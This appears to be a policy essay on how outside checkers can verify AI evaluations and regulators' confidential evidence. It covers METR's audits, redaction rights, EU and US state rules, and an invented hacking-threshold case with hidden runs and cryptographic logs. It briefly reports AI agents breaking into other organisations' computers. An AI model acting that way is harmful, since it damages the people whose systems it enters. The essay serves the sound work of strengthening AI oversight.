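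| Level | Access and scope | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, which relies heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
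| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The August investigation at OpenAI probably belongs near the first level, because it covered one incident and used data the company supplied. Employee-like access at Anthropic could come closer to the second level. None of METR's published work could rule out deception by a developer.

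Brundage and colleagues also argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. They add that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of its safety evidence could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, another AI evaluator, which would gain work from the proposal. Anthropic also has an interest in publishing less. Even so, METR's reviews support the argument, because a reader of the public August report could not have calculated the figure of 1.97.

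Confidential access adds to public disclosure but cannot replace all of it, because the public still needs to know the terms of an audit and how far its conclusions depend on hidden evidence. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, level of assurance and reasoning, with full versions for company boards and sometimes regulators. They also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, a delay of nearly four months, which is a long time in AI development.

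Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This seems sensible, because evaluators can also be targets. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Another suggestion, to have AI summarise documents too secret to share, looks less promising after METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol.

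### Access by invitation

Evaluators depend on developers for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before it, so it could probably manage without any one company's money, but it could not do the same work without access. In a footnote to the August report, METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and, to its credit, disclosed the pressure, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

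Developers' formal rights over the text of outside evaluators' reports have varied. METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published report. Sato, one of METR's researchers, later listed what METR had left out.

| METR's work | Developer's rights over the text | What readers did not see |
|---|---|---|
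| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report; no effect on the conclusions, according to METR |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the general scope and terms | Most of the direct quotations, some figures and some background on training |
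| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could remove any part or veto publication | Nothing removed |
| Assessment of faster research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, even though it had a veto, but it removed a great deal in November, when its rights were narrower. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had read only a risk report, while the November team had seen far more material that a competitor would want. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that deeper access may lead to conclusions that are better founded but backed by less published evidence.

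Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejects the idea that intellectual property justifies such tight limits. In remarks reproduced by the institute, she points out that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. The comparison is a persuasive argument for access but a weaker one for publication, because nuclear inspectors publish little of what they see. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate that AI developers have mostly lacked.

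Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. None of these measures obliges a company to open its records. Anthropic says it has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but METR still needs each company's cooperation to see anything. OpenAI could have ended the August investigation after two days, leaving METR to publish what it could learn from the 285 transcripts the company had picked.

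## Applying the five controls to an AI oversight body's evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic decided what METR could read. A regulator can demand evidence, but must then decide who else may read it. In October 2026 the European Commission revealed that its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, had sent both companies requests for information about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. The office had decided that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports. It was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the office decides not to investigate, outsiders will know the decision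 but not what the companies wrote.

### What the bodies hold and who may read it

An oversight body's evidence can contain several kinds of secret. An evaluation transcript records everything a model did during a test, which may include a working method of attack. An incident report may describe an unfixed weakness. The confidential parts of a company's safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, may reveal how the company guards its model weights. A company's declarations of computing power can reveal its research plans to competitors. An inspector's findings could include all of these.

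Current arrangements give each public body only some of this evidence.

| Body | Confidential evidence | Who else may read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents from companies; its own model evaluations | Experts the Commission appoints | Expert opinions, without confidential parts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test results and transcripts, mostly from access that developers grant by agreement | People the institute and the developer agree to admit | Whatever the institute publishes |
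| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used inside companies | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies (incident reports only) | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | The same | Other government bodies | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies (incident reports only) | Redacted audit reports; yearly anonymised totals from 2029 |

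The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public records law, and lets only staff with a specific need to know read the summaries. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has similar provisions. The UK institute belongs to a government department, so anyone can request its records, but the Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for national security and for information supplied in confidence. None of the three state laws gives outside researchers a way to apply for access.

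The states also might not hold a company's full framework. The company may remove trade secrets and security details from the version it publishes if it describes and justifies what it removed. It must keep the original for five years but does not have to send the state a copy.

Illinois will have the same gap in its audits. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is earlier than the text the governor signed.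 It entitles the auditor to unredacted material but lets the developer restrict notes and copies and require the auditor to read the material on the premises. The developer then redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state, so an outsider who checked the state's file would see less than the auditor did.

The EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models, is the nearest thing to a standing group of outside checkers. The Commission appointed 60 experts to it in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can ask to see company documents if the rapporteur, the expert in charge of the task, has the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. Members must show that the task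 is impossible without the documents and that the request covers only what the task needs. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, the Commission can obtain the documents from the company, and the rapporteur and contributors can read them through a secure system for a limited time.

The regulation doesn't mention the Five Safes but includes the same controls: a stated purpose, named people, a secure system, no more data than necessary and limits on what the panel may publish. It shows that a regulator can write these controls into law for AI evidence. But the panel exists to help the AI Office, and the procedure applies to documents from companies and gives members no right to read the office's own analysis of them.

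Separate rules on how the Commission evaluates models and appoints independent experts for the work took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. The AI Office may therefore soon hold test results that nobody else has.

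### An invented verdict and three outside checkers

Suppose a national AI Authority supervises five developers, called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, and Cedar wants to release a new model. Under the Authority's published rule, a model is below the danger threshold for hacking if it completes fewer than 10% of 300 secret test tasks. Cedar's model completes 24 of them, or 8%, and the Authority announces that it is below the threshold.

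Three outsiders will test the verdict. Okafor is a statistician, Rao evaluates language models, and Lind is a security researcher who has publicly called the threshold too lax. The table separates the rules that already exist somewhere from those added for this example.

| Control | Rule for this check | Existing model | Added here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | One question, with a free choice of methods | Humpherson's suggestion of approving whole programmes | Approval by a panel outside the Authority |
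| People | No financial ties; security clearance | EU rule against ties to developers | No ties to the Authority either |
| Settings | A supervised room; notes stay inside | Research data centres; Illinois audits | Another public agency runs the room |
| Data | Transcripts, scoring code, test plan and the model itself | Restricted sharing within an audit team, from Brundage and colleagues | A right to the complete test plan |
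| Outputs | Reproduction certificate, signed finding and list of disagreements | cascad's certificates | A judge settles disputes over what to publish |

The rule about people needs the most adjustment. The EU regulation bars panel members from having a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, but it has no matching rule about grants or contracts from the Commission. For a check on the Authority, ties to the Authority itself matter more than ties to AI providers. A government could also refuse security clearance to an inconvenient critic, so in this example the vetting agency has to give the approval panel its reasons for any refusal.

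The national statistical office runs the room, whose computers have no internet connection. The researchers can run Cedar's model there and use an AI reading tool that Cedar did not make. They need the tool because reading all 276 failed runs would take about 690 hours, or between six and seven weeks for three people each working 35 hours a week. This assumes 50,000 tokens per run, or 13.8 million in total, and uses METR's estimate of about 50 hours per million tokens.

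Okafor begins by running the Authority's scoring code on the transcripts, and gets 24 successes. That is enough for a reproduction certificate.

Rao then notices that 12 of the runs recorded as failures had stopped early because the test software crashed. The team repeats those 12 tasks, and the model completes five. The total rises to 29 out of 300, or 9.7%, so one more success would have put the model over the threshold. Okafor adds that if the 300 tasks are a fair sample of the hacking that the rule is meant to prevent, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 13%. The verdict still holds if the rule is read literally, but the evidence doesn't establish that the model's true success rate is below the threshold. All three sign a finding saying so.

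Next they write their list of disagreements, and an officer at the statistical office reviews each statement.

| Proposed statement | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Authority counted its 24 successes correctly | Publish | It adds nothing secret |
| Twelve runs crashed, and five succeeded when repeated | Publish | It concerns the Authority's procedure and is central to the finding |
| The model did best against one kind of industrial controller | Send to the judge | It helps the public judge the danger but tells attackers where to start |
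| The steps the model took to break in | Withhold | It is a working method |

In this case, the public mostly needs to know about the Authority's conduct, and publishing that information is seldom dangerous. The controls work reasonably well up to this point, largely because the dispute is about counting.

### A method that averaging cannot hide

Suppose one of the 300 transcripts contains a new method of breaking into a widely used industrial controller. Averages and minimum counts cannot hide the method, because any summary either includes it or leaves it out.

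A form with fixed answers works better. Each checker could answer "yes", "no" or "could not tell" when asked whether the figures reproduce, whether they support the verdict and whether the evidence is complete. That allows only 27 possible sets of answers, so a completed form carries about as much information as one letter of the alphabet, too little to hide an attack method. The list of disagreements carries far more information, so a person has to review it.

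No form of words can stop a reader from remembering the method. Nobody knows how likely a reader is to eventually pass it on, deliberately or carelessly, but suppose the chance is 1% for each reader. The chance that at least one does so is then 3% with three readers and 18% with a panel of 20. A larger group might make the finding more credible, but it would also make a leak more likely.

The most dangerous transcripts are often the ones a checker least needs. When the Authority says a model is safe, it has already conceded the 24 successes, so the dispute is about the failures, which are less likely to contain a working method. Okafor and Rao could read versions of the successful transcripts with the steps removed, while Lind alone reads the full text to confirm that only the steps were removed. If the Authority blocks a model, however, Cedar would say that the successes were exaggerated,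 and the checkers would have to read the full successful transcripts, which need the most protection.

Delaying a check can make some secrets safer to share. If Cedar or the maker of the controller repairs the weakness before the checkers arrive, the method loses much of its value. Nobody can repair a biological hazard like that, so a body should probably let fewer people see that evidence and accept a less thorough check.

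### Five developers and a minimum count of ten

California will publish "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. Its rules on these incidents apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. There are few such companies, which makes their information hard to anonymize. The invented Authority has the same problem with its five developers. If every published figure must cover at least ten companies, it cannot publish a table of incidents or even the total.

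Suppose it waives the rule and publishes a total of 16.

| Developer | Its own incidents | What it can work out by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 11 | The other four had 5 |
| Birch | 4 | The other four had 12 |
| Cedar | 1 | The other four had 15 |
| Dogwood | 0 | The other four had 16 |
| Elm | 0 | The other four had 16 |

Birch now knows that Alder had no more than 12 incidents, which is within 10% of the true figure. The p% rule, set at 10, would have blocked the total because the three smallest contributors had only one incident between them. If Dogwood and Elm announced that they had had no incidents, Birch and Cedar could calculate Alder's figure exactly by sharing their own figures.

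Adding random noise to the published total does not solve the problem. With ε set at 0.5, noise that hides a single incident would usually leave the total within 6 of the truth. To hide whether Alder was in the data, the noise would have to be at least 11 times larger, and the total could be wrong by 60, giving a useless figure such as 70 incidents or minus 40.

Readers may also be able to work out how many incidents one developer had by subtracting one state's total from another's, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Suppose California reports 16 incidents and New York reports 12 for the same period, and Birch is the only developer whose models do not operate in New York. Anyone who knows this can attribute the four extra incidents to Birch.

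These calculations treat a company's safety record like a patient's diagnosis. Disclosure rules protect people who gave their information for another purpose and could be hurt by a leak. A company with 11 critical incidents has a weaker claim to privacy than they do, and the public has a good reason to know its name. A legislature could solve most of the problem by requiring each developer's count to be published by name, while keeping the details of unrepaired weaknesses secret. California's law requires its yearly report to be anonymous, though there are so few companies that readers may be able to identify them anyway.

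### Who picks the checkers

The Authority would have an interest in friendly checkers. The EU's panel shows that many routine decisions could give a body influence over its reviewers. The Commission selects the members and chooses who handles each task, in consultation with the chair, whom it also appoints. Its staff run the secretariat. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who start their own inquiries work unpaid. It can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality.

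This is a normal way to run an advisory panel, and it has safeguards. Members publish their declarations of interest, and the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, bars them from taking instructions from anyone. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority can issue a formal alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand information or evaluate the model. The AI Office must consider the alert within two weeks but may then close it. That would be the wrong arrangement for checking the office's own verdict, because the office would have the final say.

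*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit the outsiders who evaluate companies' models. When an institute's own work is being examined, someone else has to accredit the examiners. In the invented case, parliament appoints a panel that keeps a list of 60 qualified people. New York plans to charge large developers a share of its AI office's running costs. A similar levy could pay the checkers through the panel, so that neither the Authority nor Cedar would set their fees.

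Drawing names from the list by lot would prevent favouritism but would not guarantee disagreement. If 15 of the 60 share Lind's doubts about the threshold, a random draw of three would include none of them 41% of the time, and a draw of five would include none 22% of the time. Letting the Authority's known critics nominate one of the three would be better, much as the Health Effects Institute appointed two published critics to its panel on air pollution.

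If the oversight body is international, several governments could each nominate a checker. A finding signed by researchers from rival countries would be hard to dismiss as a cover-up. But a government might nominate someone to collect a rival's secrets or to protect its own companies. The EU panel has members from many countries, but they serve in a personal capacity and the Commission selects them, so it offers little evidence about how rival governments' nominees would behave.

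A well-chosen team helps little if the Authority can suppress its finding. The EU's rules require the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions, except where this would disclose business secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", which is broad enough to cover an embarrassing opinion. In the invented case, the Authority must publish the finding within 30 days, the period Illinois gives developers to publish their audit reports. It may ask the judge to remove a detail, but must describe what was removed and why, as California requires of companies. It may never remove the fact that a checker disagrees. Each checker signs separately, so Okafor and Rao cannot outvote Lind.

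### Runs missing from the file

Okafor, Rao and Lind found the crashed runs because the Authority had given them the transcripts. Suppose the Authority had also tested Cedar's model with better hacking tools, and the model had completed 39 tasks, or 13%. If the Authority left those transcripts out of the room, the team would never know about that test.

A cryptographic commitment, which cryptographers developed for other purposes, would make this harder. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one word in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The Authority adds a secret random number to each file before hashing it, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about what the file contains.

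1. Before testing starts, the Authority publishes the hash of its test plan, which lists 300 tasks under three set-ups, or 900 runs.
2. After each run, its computers automatically add the hash of the transcript to a public log.
3. The checkers receive the plan and the transcripts, calculate the hashes again and compare them with the log.

If the team received only 300 transcripts, it would see from the log's 900 entries that 600 were missing and ask for them. The Authority couldn't rewrite an awkward transcript undetected, because the new hash would not match the one in the log. The public would learn how many runs there had been, but not what happened in them.

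A commitment fixes the evidence from the moment someone logs it, but it does not prove that the transcript was genuine when it was logged, or that officials logged every run. They could try the better tools informally, see the model do well and leave that set-up out of the plan. To detect this, the checkers need a second source, like the published figures that exposed Facebook's missing users. Cedar's servers would have a record of every session the Authority opened. If they recorded 1,140 sessions and the log has 900, the Authority has to explain the other 240. But Cedar wants its model approved, so it might also be willing to overlook the missing sessions. Its records would be much better evidence if the Authority had blocked the model.

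Unlike someone who studies old medical records, the checkers can run the model again. Suppose officials had falsely recorded 12 successes as failures. If the team repeated 60 of the 300 tasks at random, it would have a 94% chance of including at least one of the 12. The sample would probably include only two or three of them, and a model does not behave identically every time, so the team would have to repeat each task several times before accusing anyone. This works only if Cedar has to preserve the exact version that the Authority tested. The team also cannot use this method to check evidence from an incident or from an inspector's conversation with an engineer, because neither can be rerun.

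Staff may know about evidence that appears in no log. Californian law protects developers' safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Giving the Authority's own staff a similar right to speak to the checkers would cost almost nothing. It is probably the best protection against deliberate omission, because the Authority could then hide the test that used better tools only if everyone who had worked on it stayed silent.

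### Accountability or more people to trust

Supporters of vetted checking can point out that under the present state laws, a regulator could misread an incident report and no independent researcher would have a right to check its reading. The California Legislature justified its exemptions by saying that the reports might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A transcript containing a working attack cannot sensibly be published, so if vetted readers do not see it, realistically no outsider will. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. In the invented case, the public learned that a comfortable 8% was really a marginal 9.7%, without learning how to attack anything. If the officials had expected Lind to read their transcripts, they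 would probably have looked into the 12 crashes themselves.

Opponents can answer that citizens still cannot see the evidence and now have to trust three more people. Vetting favours people already comfortable with government, and shared training may lead the three to adopt the Authority's assumptions. Officials who can cite a signed certificate may feel less pressure to publish anything else, so a procedure meant to compensate for secrecy could increase it. Three people with a few weeks in a room also cannot match the scrutiny of an open public. The researchers who found the flaws in Australia's Medicare release and in Facebook's data were not part of any official check. In the same law that exempts the reports from disclosure, the California Legislature found that transparency can advance accountability and public trust.

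Experts also cannot decide for the public how much danger to tolerate in return for a model's benefits. Okafor can say whether a model completes 10% of the tasks, but a security clearance gives nobody a better claim to decide whether society should accept a model that completes 9%.

The supporters are right about the transcripts, but the Authority can publish its threshold, as the opponents want, without helping an attacker. It can also safely publish the general kinds of task, the number of runs, the names of the checkers and the terms of their access. If it kept the 10% threshold secret too, citizens would learn almost nothing from a certificate that the model was "below the threshold". To stop the secure room from becoming an excuse for secrecy, the checkers could also list every document they had read that they thought the Authority could safely publish.
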